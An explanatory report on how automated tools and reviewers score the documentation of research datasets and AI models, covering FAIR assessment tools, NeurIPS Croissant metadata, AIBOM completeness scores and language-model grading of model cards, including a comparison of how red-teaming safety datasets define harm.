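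This is some evidence that annotation helps people find datasets they can combine. It does not establish that datasets with more passes are more usable, because the researchers selected the eight datasets for their shared outcome. They mainly compared types of model (regression with classification, and general models with models for one kind of material). A direct test would give modellers datasets with many passes and datasets with few, without revealing the scores, and record how many of each they could reuse and how long it took.

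The failure on new data also suggests that shared variable names are not enough. Two laboratories can both report dose, exposure time and viability and still get different results because they prepared the particles differently. Dumit, Furxhi and colleagues (2025) write that the FAIR principles "do not address data quality" in *Challenges and Future Directions in Assessing the Quality and Completeness*, a position paper by more than 40 nanosafety researchers. Ammar and Willighagen co-wrote the paper, so NSDRA's own developers do not present FAIRness as a substitute for good data.

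### What do language-model safety datasets document?

No one appears to have published FAIR scores for the datasets researchers use to test language model safety. Many of these datasets are on Hugging Face, so their scores would probably be similar, as they were for the 13 datasets in the University of Edinburgh's repository. The more interesting differences between the safety datasets are in what their creators counted as harmful.

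Many of these datasets are for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. They contain prompts or conversations designed to provoke a model into a harmful response. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate such datasets, and also compared four widely used ones:

| Dataset | Year | What counts as harm |
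|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Outputs that human raters consider harmful |
| AdvBench | 2023 | Outputs that violate the model's safety constraints |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | Unsafe outputs and successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) |
| HarmBench | 2024 | Outputs in a standard set of categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm |

A model could therefore do well on one of these datasets and badly on another without any change in its behaviour. HarmBench has a category for an insulting poem about an ethnic group, but under AdvBench's definition, whether the poem counts as harmful depends on what the model's developer prohibits. An indicator of the NSDRA type, such as "the dataset reports a definition of harm", could pass all four datasets without showing that their definitions differ.

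Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the design of red-teaming prompts depends on choices that people rarely document, such as which harms to include, which languages to cover and whose judgement to rely on. Most of the datasets use English prompts, and institutions in richer countries created the great majority. A user who does not know that a dataset's prompts are in English might take a good result as evidence that a model is safe in Swahili.

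DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot, is an example of a dataset with fuller documentation. According to its description, people were instructed to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers in conversations of at most five turns. Safety experts labelled the conversations, and so did a diverse crowd of raters, because the creators wanted to study how judgements of safety differ between groups. From this, a reader can tell that the dataset is better suited to studying disagreement about offensive remarks than to testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

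### Croissant and the NeurIPS checks

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets. It is based on JSON-LD and comes from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds fields for "responsible AI", many of them modelled on the dataset documentation of Hugging Face and Kaggle. Version 1.0 has 20 such fields, including ones for how people collected the data, who labelled them, known biases, limitations, recommended uses and social impact. It also has a field, absent from NSDRA, for describing missing data.

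Nineteen of the 20 fields take text, and the other, the period of data collection, takes dates. Text suits information such as a dataset's social impact, which is hard to describe with a checkbox. But a program can easily tell only whether a text field has been filled in, not whether its contents make sense.

The specification's own examples contain three harmless slips that a test would miss if it checked only for the presence of text. The example for DICES-350 gives the dataset's name as "DICES-30". Another, for satellite images of burned land, gives the name as "Name of the dataset", evidently a placeholder that nobody replaced, and fills the field for the type of data collection with the number and size of the images.

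NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has made some of this metadata compulsory. NeurIPS (2026) announced that every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track must include responsible-AI metadata in its Croissant file. Authors can test the file with an online validator before they submit. A public copy of NeurIPS's validator lists four checks:

- The file is valid JSON.
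- It follows the Croissant format.
- All the required responsible-AI fields are present.
- The validator can generate records from the dataset within a reasonable time.

The last check goes further than NSDRA because the validator has to load some of the data. It would catch a dead download link or a file that does not match the structure described in the metadata, but not wrong answers in a dataset of chemistry questions, or a statement that experts reviewed every question when they reviewed only ten.

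NeurIPS asks authors for more than its software can verify. Its guidance in the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the fields, is to describe a dataset's actual distribution, for example by stating which countries most of the annotators came from, rather than write that the dataset "may contain demographic bias". For each recommended use, authors should give evidence that the dataset measures what they intend, such as expert validation, human baselines or an independent audit. The editor checks which fields are present, so the vague sentence about bias and a careful table of the annotators' backgrounds would get the same result.

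One field records whether the dataset contains synthetic data, such as text written by a language model. NeurIPS describes a "yes" as only the starting point and strongly encourages authors to name the generator and explain how they validated its output. These details would matter a great deal for a set of hazardous chemistry questions, because questions written by a chatbot might cover only material chatbots can already produce, and a model could then score well without dangerous expertise.

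NeurIPS also has human reviewers assess the submissions, and its instructions to them include specific guidance on datasets. The automated checks are useful because they spare reviewers from opening broken files and looking for missing sections. But it would be misleading to quote the validator's result as evidence of a dataset's quality.

### How do FAIR tests treat restricted data?

Some safety data should not be public. Detailed answers about nerve agents could help someone make one, and attackers can use a list of working jailbreaks as it is. Publication can also ruin a test, because later models may be trained on the questions and score well by memorising the answers. NeurIPS warns in its editor that people routinely misuse evaluation datasets for training, and suggests access controls, gated release and usage agreements as possible safeguards.

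The FAIR principles allow such restrictions, and the tests do not penalise secrecy as such. In the 2020 workflow, all six datasets passed every test of how users retrieve data because the repositories used HTTP, the standard web protocol. One of these tests covered authentication, but it required only that the protocol could support a login, which HTTP can.

Ammar and colleagues conceded in 2020 that this was "a very narrow definition" of accessibility. The tests do not check whether a restriction admits only the people who should have access. A dataset would pass if a committee of chemists vetted each applicant within a week, but it would also pass if applicants had to write to an email address that nobody checked, or if the login page worked but the files were also on a public server.

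Restricted datasets can still lose points when a tool needs to open the files. F-UJI, for example, cannot examine files behind a login. The NeurIPS validator would presumably have the same difficulty generating records from a dataset it had no permission to read. A low score could then result from responsible security, and the owners could raise it by making the data less secure.

NSDRA avoids this problem because it never needs the files. The owners of a restricted dataset can publish a page that lists its variables, and anyone can assess the page without seeing anything dangerous. But outsiders cannot check whether the list is accurate, as they could with an open dataset by downloading the file. A reviewer with authorised access could compare a sample of the listed variables with the data and publish the number of errors.

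## Do FAIR scores agree with each other and with the data?

Most researchers have run two FAIR tools on the same dataset to see whether the scores match, because this is much easier than comparing the dataset's metadata with its contents, which takes time and sometimes special permission. A mismatch means that at least one tool is wrong or that the two measure different things. A match is weaker evidence, because both tools can make the same mistake.

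### Two tools and three datasets

Sun and colleagues scored three public datasets with F-UJI and the FAIR Evaluator. They also studied FAIR-Checker but did not score the datasets separately with it, because it used the FAIR Evaluator's tests at the time.

| Dataset | Publisher | F-UJI | FAIR Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoData | PANGAEA, an earth science repository | 16 of 16 (100%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
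| CORD-19 | Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets | 12 of 16 (75%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| NL-Covid-19 | The Dutch public health institute | 11 of 16 (69%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |

F-UJI's percentage was higher than the FAIR Evaluator's every time, by 10 to 23 points, partly because the tools test different things. GeoData failed five of the FAIR Evaluator's tests, but four covered features that F-UJI doesn't test. Without those four, GeoData would have passed 17 of 18 tests, or 94%.

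The remaining failure came from a real disagreement about whether the data had a persistent identifier. F-UJI accepted GeoData's DOI. The FAIR Evaluator treated the DOI as the metadata's identifier and the download link as the data's, and failed the dataset because an ordinary download link is not persistent.

F-UJI and the FAIR Evaluator gave CORD-19 opposite results for the same licence entry. Kaggle's metadata listed the licence as "Other (specified in description)", which a person would have followed up by reading the description. F-UJI passed the dataset because the licence field was not empty. The FAIR Evaluator failed it because it requires a valid value, such as the web address of a licence. Both tools followed their own rules correctly. F-UJI's rule suits someone who wants to know whether the publisher mentioned a licence at all, while the FAIR Evaluator's suits a program that has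 to decide whether it may copy the files.

### Larger comparisons

These tests date from 2021, and both tools have changed since, but newer studies have found similar gaps. *AgentFAIR* (Chen and Pai, 2026) compared existing tools, including F-UJI and FAIR-Checker, on 50 geospatial datasets from ten repositories. The standard deviation of a dataset's scores across tools averaged 15.0 points out of 100 and reached 30.3 for one dataset. Scores of 40, 50, 70 and 75, for example, have a standard deviation of about 15.

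Some of the disagreement comes from how tools read web pages, rather than from how anyone interprets the FAIR principles. Many repositories now build their landing pages with JavaScript, which fills in the text after the page has loaded. A tool that reads only the initial code may find almost nothing on a page that looks normal to a person.

Tools sometimes disagree even on criteria they share, so differences in coverage explain only part of the disagreement. *Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems* (2023) compared three tools on three knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. On criteria that at least two of the tools shared, the results matched almost completely for Findable, about 78% of the time for Interoperable, and about 67% for Accessible and Reusable.

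Lu, Wein and Werth (2026), in *Measuring FAIR Data Compliance in German Energy Research*, ran F-UJI and FAIR-Checker on 384 energy datasets, a random sample from 1,545. They rescaled FAIR-Checker's results to match F-UJI's and compared the averages. On Interoperable, F-UJI's average was 24% higher. On Reusable, the answer depended on which of F-UJI's own outputs they used:

| F-UJI output | F-UJI's average for Reusable, compared with FAIR-Checker's |
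|---|---|
| Points | 48% higher |
| Maturity level | 4% lower |

Both rows cover the same datasets. Maturity depends only on the highest-level test passed, so a dataset that passes many easy tests but fails the hardest ones could have a good points score and a mediocre maturity score. Lu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it means that a claim such as "F-UJI gives higher scores than FAIR-Checker" can be true for one output and false for the other.

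They suggest that F-UJI usually scores higher because it can use the metadata a repository has attached to a DOI, while FAIR-Checker depends on the landing page, where metadata are less standardised. This is plausible, although they did not test it by comparing what each tool had collected. They also found that institutions with a high average from one tool did not necessarily have one from the other. This matters more than a constant gap would, because a funder could still use either tool to rank its grant holders if one always scored 20 points lower.

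### Tools and the customs of a field

A dataset may follow its own field's rules closely and still score badly on a general test. *Comparing FAIR Assessment Tools and their Alignment with FAIR Implementation Profiles* (Valdestilhas, Windhouwer and colleagues, 2025) examined this for two research communities in the humanities and social sciences. A FAIR implementation profile is a community's published answers to 21 questions about its practices, such as which metadata format it uses and where it lists its datasets.

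Valdestilhas and colleagues chose one dataset to represent each of two communities. The Awetí dataset documents an endangered language and belongs to the CLARIN network of language archives. The Banen dataset covers jobs and wages in the Netherlands and is found through the ODISSEI portal for social science. The researchers scored both datasets with FAIR-Checker and with FAIR Enough, a tool with 22 tests.

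| Dataset | FAIR-Checker | FAIR Enough | Same result on the ten shared metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awetí | 16.67% | 3 of 22 (14%) | 7 |
| Banen | 70.83% | 10 of 22 (45%) | 5 |

On Banen, the tools agreed as often as two tossed coins would, though ten metrics are too few to conclude much from that.

The low scores for Awetí are more informative. CLARIN had technical requirements for its archives before the FAIR principles existed, and it reviews each certified archive every three years. Its archives describe their holdings in CMDI, a metadata format that general tools mostly cannot interpret. FAIR Enough also failed to detect the dataset's Handle, a type of persistent identifier. Both datasets appear in the catalogues their communities use, but neither tool checks those catalogues. FAIR Enough instead checks whether the search engine Bing can find the data.

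A linguist would know where to look for the Awetí recordings and how to read the description, but both tools scored the dataset below 20%. The score still means something, since a researcher from another field might struggle in much the same way as the tools. Valdestilhas and colleagues suggest that CLARIN also publish its core metadata in a general format on each landing page. That would help outsiders and raise the score but do little for linguists.

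### How the tool builders responded

Developers of FAIR tools have acknowledged these problems for years. In 2022, *FAIR Assessment Tools*, by the European Open Science Cloud (EOSC) Task Force on FAIR Metrics and Data Quality, reported that different tools often gave the same object widely different results. EOSC is an effort to connect Europe's research data services. The task force brought the developers of several tools together to agree on a common method.

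Wilkinson, Sansone and colleagues, in *Report on "FAIR Signposting" and its uptake by the community*, describe challenges that used game-like competition to encourage publishers to improve their data. The publishers were well motivated, but the competition could also lead them to choose whichever tool gave the best score, which made disagreement between tools an urgent practical problem.

The developers' main proposal was that every tool should collect metadata in the same way. FAIR Signposting puts a few typed links on each landing page:

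- A "cite-as" link leads to the permanent identifier.
- A "describedby" link leads to the metadata record.
- An "item" link leads to the data.

A tool can follow these links instead of trying half a dozen methods that might not work. The laboratory with the 500 chemistry questions could put its metadata in a separate file and add the links to its page. Every tool that supports FAIR Signposting would then start from the same file.

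The group also created reference web pages, 75 at the time of the report, for which the correct result is known. For example, one page's metadata includes a persistent identifier and another's does not. If a tool confuses the two, it has an error that its developers can fix. These pages partly provide the calibration standards that Huber found lacking, but they check individual tests and do not establish what a dataset that scores 60% should look like.

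The developers agreed on six acceptable types of persistent identifier, including DOI and Handle. Any other type gets "undetermined" instead of a fail, because a program can't measure whether whoever runs the identifier system will keep their promise of persistence. They wanted the same result when a community claims to follow a standard that is missing from the registries. For some of CLARIN's practices, "undetermined" would have been fairer than a fail.

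*Community-driven governance of FAIRness assessment* (Wilkinson, Sansone and colleagues, 2023) proposes a shared body to review FAIR tests and decide which are valid. In one of its examples, clinical trial researchers decide that a trial's metadata must link to its pre-registration, the public plan filed before the trial began. They submit a test, experts suggest a more common label for the link, and the researchers revise the test until the body approves it. NSDRA's indicators for nanosafety data could go through a similar process. Wilkinson and colleagues also insist that FAIR assessments should help people improve, and that nobody should use them "to judge or punish".

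OSTrails, a European project, has taken up much of this work. It separates the code that runs a test from the benchmark, a community's definition of what counts as FAIR, and from the algorithm that turns test results into a score. EOSC's *FAIRness Reference Model* describes plans to harmonise ten tools, with a timeline that runs to the end of 2026. Adoption is still early in some places. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *Oxford leads in shaping FAIR evaluation and guidance for institutional repositories* reports that Oxford has written the narrative part of a benchmark for university repositories but is still developing the software to run it.

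These rules should remove some of the disagreements in the 2021 comparison. The developers agreed that one identifier could serve for both data and metadata, which would resolve the disagreement over GeoData's DOI. The disagreement over CORD-19's licence requires a common rule on what counts as a licence, rather than more consistent metadata collection, because both tools had already found the text.

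Other differences will remain. Tools will still have to search landing pages that lack the new links, and many of these pages belong to small repositories with few technical staff. Communities will also keep different benchmarks on purpose. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science archives, points out that a genomics database and a survey archive have different requirements. The same dataset can therefore get two different scores without an error in either, as the social science datasets did when Huber and colleagues rescored them. Joint governance can make the reason for the difference visible, but it cannot determine which benchmark a particular reader should care about.

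Harmonised tools can also give the same wrong answer. For example, none of them would detect that a publisher had no right to grant a licence.

### Do people agree with each other?

Software can't fairly be expected to score more consistently than experts. In *Assessing the use of HL7 FHIR for implementing the FAIR guiding principles*, van Damme, Löbe and colleagues (2024) asked two medical informaticians to assess MIMIC-IV-ED, a set of anonymised records from emergency department visits. The raters independently marked 41 indicators as pass or fail, once for the original plain tables and once for a version converted to FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data.

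They agreed on 31 indicators for the original version (76%) and 32 for the FHIR version (78%). Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.51 for the original version and 0.38 for the FHIR version, even though raw agreement was slightly higher for the FHIR version. On the FHIR version, one rater passed 28 of the 41 indicators and the other passed 37. Two raters with those pass rates would agree on about 65% of the indicators by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.780 − 0.647) ÷ (1 − 0.647) = 0.38. With only 41 indicators, both kappas are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.26 to 0.75 for the original version and about 0.10 to 0.66 for the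 FHIR version.

These disagreements greatly changed the scores. Van Damme and colleagues weighted each indicator 1, 2 or 3, for a maximum of 95 points. The table shows the scores calculated from each rater's own marks using those weights.

| Version | Rater A alone | Rater B alone | Final score after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 56 | 60 |
| FHIR | 69 | 87 | 82 |

According to the study, converting the dataset to FHIR made it 37% more FAIR, but rater A's marks alone show it becoming slightly less FAIR. The raters differed over questions such as which identifier belongs to the data, much as F-UJI and the FAIR Evaluator did. They settled seven of their 19 disagreements by discussion, and a third expert decided the other 12.

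Other experts have agreed more closely. Chen and Pai report a kappa of 0.71, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters, among experts who assessed 15 geospatial datasets. The datasets and rating scale were different, so the higher kappa does not show that these experts are better raters. Chen and Pai's tool, which uses language models to judge each principle, matched the experts' majority judgement 82% of the time. Over five runs on ten datasets, it gave the same mark 89% of the time, or 71% without a second model to check its work.

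People and tools can also reach similar conclusions. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* (2026) describes a dataset on infections that patients caught in a Chinese hospital. Two of its authors assessed their own dataset and judged that it fully met 13 of 15 indicators and partly met the other two. F-UJI gave it 80%, and the one automated indicator the dataset failed, on machine-readable vocabularies, matched a weakness the authors had identified.

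Human raters who disagree can explain their scores. Van Damme and colleagues had each rater write down why an indicator passed or failed, so the third expert could judge their reasons. F-UJI's log can serve the same purpose if someone reads it.

### Low scores for well-documented data

The Dutch COVID dataset in Sun and colleagues' comparison has a valid licence in its machine-readable metadata, so it should pass a licence check. According to their discussion, both tools failed it, although their results table gives F-UJI a pass. F-UJI did not find the licence field. The FAIR Evaluator found two licence statements but read only the first, "Geen beperkingen" ("no restrictions"), and rejected it. The valid licence was in the second.

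*The Dataset Friction Framework* (Pidduck and Modigliani, 2026) reports a more serious case at the German weather service. F-UJI gave the service's daily climate observations 42%, which would normally suggest careless documentation. But when Pidduck and Modigliani visited the page themselves, they found an open, machine-readable licence and a documented format, and could download the data without an account.

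F-UJI's log contained the explanation. The weather service's server had repeatedly returned error 403 (access forbidden) because its anti-scraping defences had identified F-UJI as a robot. The page's code also described it as a "website" instead of a "dataset", and the log included a note that F-UJI might be the wrong tool for such a page. Pidduck and Modigliani do not say how many points the page lost to each problem. Running F-UJI again with access to the server would have helped to separate their effects.

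The log included a warning that connection problems might have affected the result, but F-UJI still reported 42%. Someone assessing a single dataset might notice the warning, but nobody will read every log in a survey as large as Samuel and Mietchen's.

This is a single documented case, and nobody knows how common the problem is. It could easily affect AI documentation, since companies have good reasons to block robots that copy their websites. Pidduck and Modigliani propose a tool that behaves more like a user, by trying to download files and log in. They also say that it must respect a site's defences, so the German server might block it too, but the tool could then record that it was blocked. F-UJI could do something similar by withholding the percentage when it cannot read the page.

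The evidence from chemical safety is more mixed. *FAIR evaluation of ten widely used chemical datasets* (Da Silveira, Freudenthal and Deladiennee, 2024) assessed ten public sources on chemicals, including hazardous ones, with F-UJI and FAIR-Checker and then by hand. The highest automatic score was 54 out of 100. The manual review found that the sources met several criteria the tools had marked as failed. The tools had missed the relevant information because it was absent from the metadata or in a format they could not interpret.

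For three of the ten sources, the automatic score was at least 50% and the manual score was above 75%. One of the three, the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, explains on its website where its data come from and how people may use them, but it leaves both out of its metadata. Failing it on these points is reasonable under the FAIR principles, which ask for information that machines can use, but would mislead a toxicologist who wants to know whether the documentation exists.

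Another five sources did badly by both methods, with automatic scores below 25% and manual scores below 50%, which suggests that the tools were not simply too harsh. CosIng, the European Commission's database of cosmetic ingredients, does not let users download its list of substances in a machine-readable format, so a low score for reuse seems fair.

The score could also depend on which web address the researchers entered. ChemSpider, a database of chemical structures, scored about 22% at its own address and considerably more at the address of its entry in FAIRsharing, a catalogue of research databases. ChemSpider's publisher does not maintain that entry, which may be out of date, so the higher score partly measures someone else's description of ChemSpider.

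In the manual review, Da Silveira and colleagues also found different substances with the same CAS number in the European Chemicals Agency's list of registered substances. A CAS number is supposed to identify a chemical uniquely. They recommend that the agency add machine-readable metadata, which would raise the FAIR score, but a program that looks up a substance by its CAS number could still retrieve the hazards of the wrong one.

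### Two datasets with 92%

Pidduck and Modigliani also looked at what a high score leaves out. They compared two datasets produced by their employer, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and the other is ECMWF's open forecast data. F-UJI gave both 92%.

Anyone can download the forecasts without an account. To get ERA5, a user has to register, obtain an access token (a kind of password for programs) and wait in a queue while the system processes the request. Pidduck and Modigliani rated both datasets for friction, or user effort, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for a scientist who knows the programming language Python but is new to the service.

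| Type of friction | Open forecast data | ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and understanding the data | 1 | 2 |
| Access and delivery | 1 | 3 |
| Licence | 1 | 1 |
| Structure and format | 2 | 2 |
| Tools and support | 1 | 2 |
| Overall complexity | 2 | 3 |

Pidduck and Modigliani assigned these ratings themselves and did not measure whether independent raters would agree. They also adjusted their scoring instrument until it reproduced their ratings, so it cannot be used to check them. The difference in access is easy to verify because only one of the two services requires an account, but the one-point differences are closer to opinion.

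To show that friction affects real users, Pidduck and Modigliani analysed 18,556 support requests to ECMWF from January 2024 to May 2026. About 31% contained words associated with trouble finding or understanding data, and 12% mentioned passwords, access tokens or similar matters. Complaints included slow ERA5 downloads. But the published counts combine many of ECMWF's services, so readers cannot tell from them how much more support ERA5 needs than the forecasts. Pidduck and Modigliani treat the counts as lower bounds, which seems doubtful for the largest category. Its search terms included "example" and "guide", so a request containing the phrase "for example" could count as evidence of confusion.

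F-UJI's score for ERA5 may still be correct. The FAIR principles allow registration, and Pidduck and Modigliani write that FAIR was never meant to measure how easy data are to use. Some friction is also useful, since registration lets ECMWF limit abuse and contact users about important changes, and queues share out computing capacity when demand is high. Pidduck and Modigliani do consider the slow processing of requests a defect, but the 92% score does not distinguish it from useful friction.

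Their survey of 581 users of ECMWF's open data perhaps better illustrates the gap between metadata and use. The data carry a standard Creative Commons licence, which a FAIR tool can detect in a fraction of a second. Yet 43% of the users said they did not know the licence terms.

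## How are AI model cards scored by machine?

A program can score a model card by sorting its contents into fields and counting how many are filled, much as FAIR tools count passed tests. It can also have language models grade the text. Counting is easy and anyone can repeat it, but a filled field may contain nothing useful. A language model can distinguish a page of test results from a one-line assurance, but someone then has to check its grading.

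### Counting fields

The AIBOM Generator is a free field-counting tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face. The tool collects the model's metadata, card, licence and configuration details and arranges them in CycloneDX, a standard format for software inventories. It then scores the resulting inventory, or AIBOM, for completeness out of 100.

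According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that software inventories should cover AI models and their data, and the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies backed the idea in 2025 and 2026.

The AIBOM Generator sorts fields into five categories:

- Required fields (20 points) make the file a valid CycloneDX record.
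- Metadata (20 points) includes the model's purpose and supplier.
- Component basics (20 points) include its name, version and licence.
- Model card (30 points) covers training data, limitations, safety risks and similar topics.
- External references (10 points) are links to the website, download location, source code and paper.

The calculation is:

Category score = weight × fields present ÷ fields in the category

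Final score = sum of the five category scores × penalty factor

The penalty is 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. A separate 5% penalty applies if five or more "important" fields are missing, and a model can receive both penalties.

Fields in the same category count equally, so a language model's vocabulary size is worth as much as an assessment of its safety risks. Both are model-card fields, worth roughly 2 points each before the penalty, while a link to a research paper is worth 2.5.

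### What a score of 54 contains

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran the tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54.31. Required fields were 100% complete, while model-card fields averaged 19.51%.

A score of 54 sounds like a half-documented model, but the scale starts well above zero in practice. The lowest score in the study was 46.6, which matches the lowest result in each category:

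| Category | Lowest share of fields | Points | Fields present in all or nearly all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20.0 | Format name, format version, serial number, record version |
| Metadata | 40% | 8.0 | Purpose, supplier |
| Component basics | 71.5% | 14.3 | Name, type, version, package address, description |
| Model card | 6% | 1.8 | None listed |
| External references | 50% | 5.0 | Website, download location |
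| Subtotal | | 49.1 | |
| After the 5% penalty | | 46.6 | |

The lowest score is 49.1 points before the penalty, and 47.3 of those points (96%) come from fields that practically every record has. By the same count, these fields supply about 83% of the average model's points. The average model scores less than 8 points above the minimum, and the best scores only 22 points above it.

The 20 points for required fields don't measure the developer's work. The generator writes the format name and serial number itself, and Erfan and colleagues checked that each file had the expected CycloneDX structure before analysing it. A model with an empty card therefore gets the same 20 points as one with thorough documentation.

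The penalty does little to separate models either. The average category scores add up to 57.0, and subtracting 5% gives 54.2, almost exactly the reported average, so nearly every model seems to have lost the same 5%.

The highest score was 68.7, shared by 269 models. Many were compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, made by other people to run on smaller computers. A copy's card may describe the original model more fully than the effects of compression, but readers cannot tell this from the score.

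The score also didn't reliably indicate which documentation a model had. Among models that declared their training data and linked to a paper, 84% of those without a licence had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 37% of those with one. Erfan and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could be due to a shared template. A buyer who rejected every model without a licence would discard many of the records that state limitations.

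### Placeholders and missing fields

The description field was present in 99.99% of the AIBOMs, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained a meaningful description. The others had placeholder text. So many developers are unlikely to have written placeholders themselves, so the generator probably inserts one when it cannot find a description. If so, it gives the model credit for the placeholder, much as F-UJI once gave credit for the word "None".

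The opposite error probably occurred too. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics, were missing from all 97,940 records, even though intended use and metrics are standard sections of a model card. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had people read the cards of 500 sentiment-analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 15% of the cards gave at least some information about direct use, and about 26% gave some about evaluation. These models were not especially well documented, so a true figure of zero across 97,940 models is implausible.

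Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. They checked a sample of 100 AIBOMs by hand, but compared their extracted scores with the generator's reports, not with the original model cards. That check could catch a copying error in their pipeline but not a section the generator overlooked.

A completeness score from this tool therefore depends on both what the developer wrote and what the software could find. The description field gives false passes and the intended-use field appears to give false fails, and these errors do not usefully cancel out. To raise the score, a developer may need to rewrite a good paragraph in a form the tool recognises.

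OWASP claims that the score measures more than this. The tool's page says that the score "evaluates how well the model is documented", and OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) adds that the generator helped teams understand how "trustworthy" the documentation is. The formula doesn't test trustworthiness, because the tool never compares a field with the model it describes. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a tool for producing signed AIBOMs during training, notes that developers write model cards by hand, so nobody can guarantee that the cards are complete or accurate.

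The field-by-field report is more useful than the total because it can show a developer that a licence or a paper link is missing, and either is easy to add. Erfan and colleagues advise users to inspect individual fields before relying on an AIBOM, and they want future tools to report empty wording separately from missing fields.

### Grading the text with language models

A language model can recognise information under an unfamiliar heading, which a program that counts fields may miss. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, most of which a program that looked only for "Intended Use" would miss.

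Their system, the AI Transparency Atlas, grades a model in five steps:

1. For each topic on a fixed list, such as jailbreaks or training data, it writes search queries about the model.
2. It sends them to the search service Perplexity, which returns passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories.
3. Three language models independently read the passages and label the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
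4. The label that most of the three chose becomes the result.
5. The system converts the labels into points, using a weight for each topic, and adds them up.

The field counter cannot distinguish a brief mention of a test from a detailed report. The sentence "We tested the model for dangerous chemistry knowledge" should be labelled "mentioned", while a table of questions, results and comparisons with novices should be labelled "detailed".

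The AI Transparency Atlas also collects evidence from several documents, so a developer does not lose points for putting safety tests in a separate report. It relies entirely on what a search can find, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses information that developers supply. Mamirov and colleagues argue that a regulator or customer without special access is in the same position.

Grading 50 models cost less than $3, or under six cents each. At six cents, grading all of the roughly 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would cost about $192,000. This is far cheaper than paying people to read the cards, but it is only worthwhile if the grades are accurate.

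### How the weights shape the result

The AI Transparency Atlas gives 45% of its points to two safety sections:

| Section | Weight | Topics listed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 9 |
| Critical risk | 20% | 5 |
| Model details | 15% | 9 |
| Model data | 15% | 3 |
| Intended use | 10% | 3 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | 3 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | 3 |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 1 |
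| Total | 100% | 36 |

The critical risk section covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, child safety and privacy. A developer could leave it out and still score 80% by fully documenting everything else. Some individual weights are also odd for a safety-focused system. Red-teaming results are worth 1%, while the token count is worth 2%.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, chose weights on a different basis. They drew up a list of 217 items from 240 popular AI projects and based their scoring on how often projects already report each item. This shows developers what is normal to include, but it may give little weight to an important safety test because few developers report it. One person did all the coding for the list and later rechecked a small sample, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have produced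 the same list.

The table of topics in *AI Transparency Atlas* has 36 rows, but the text refers to 23 subsections throughout, including where it describes grading the 50 models. Mamirov and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have expanded the table without updating the text, which would be harmless. But if the system graded only 23 of the 36 topics, it is unclear how the weights for the other 13 entered the scores.

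The paper also does not specify how many points "mentioned" earns, although half marks would be a natural choice, or what happens if the three language models choose three different labels. Someone trying to reproduce a score of 80% would have to guess both.

### Can the ranking be trusted?

Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored around 80%, while smaller developers scored between 40% and 65%. They do not name OpenAI among the four leaders, although their review of five leading models' documents found that OpenAI's GPT-5 system card had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections, which carry the most weight in the score.

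A developer's score combines several models, so the explanation may be that some of OpenAI's had much thinner documentation than GPT-5. The search could also have returned a blog post instead of the relevant pages of the system card. Readers cannot tell from the published results which of these happened.

The 50 models lost the most points for deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each topic is worth 4 points per model, so these losses were 74%, 62% and 58% of the 200 points available per topic. They probably reflect, in part, a serious gap in safety reporting. But the system has no "not applicable" label, so a model loses as many points for an irrelevant topic as for a neglected one. The 50 models included vision models, and a developer has little reason to test an image classifier for deception.

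Mamirov and colleagues did not compare their system's grades with human ones. They report validating it on many kinds of models, but this shows only that it ran on them, not that its labels were correct. Chen and Pai checked their language-model tool for FAIR scoring against experts and found 82% agreement.

A majority vote does not replace such a comparison. When three language models vote, two can outvote one that misreads a passage, but all three read the same search results. If the search misses the right document, all three will probably report the information as absent. They may also all tend to overrate long, confident text.

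The labels from Kadasi and colleagues would be a reasonable test of the three language models. Four people each judged 39 parts of all 500 model cards, making about 78,000 judgements. They labelled the information in each part as full, partial or absent, which is close to the scale in the AI Transparency Atlas, and also settled disagreements by majority vote. Running the models on the same cards would show how often they matched the human majority and whether they scored more generously. But the cards contain little about weapons or deception, so the test would be less informative about the most heavily weighted topics.

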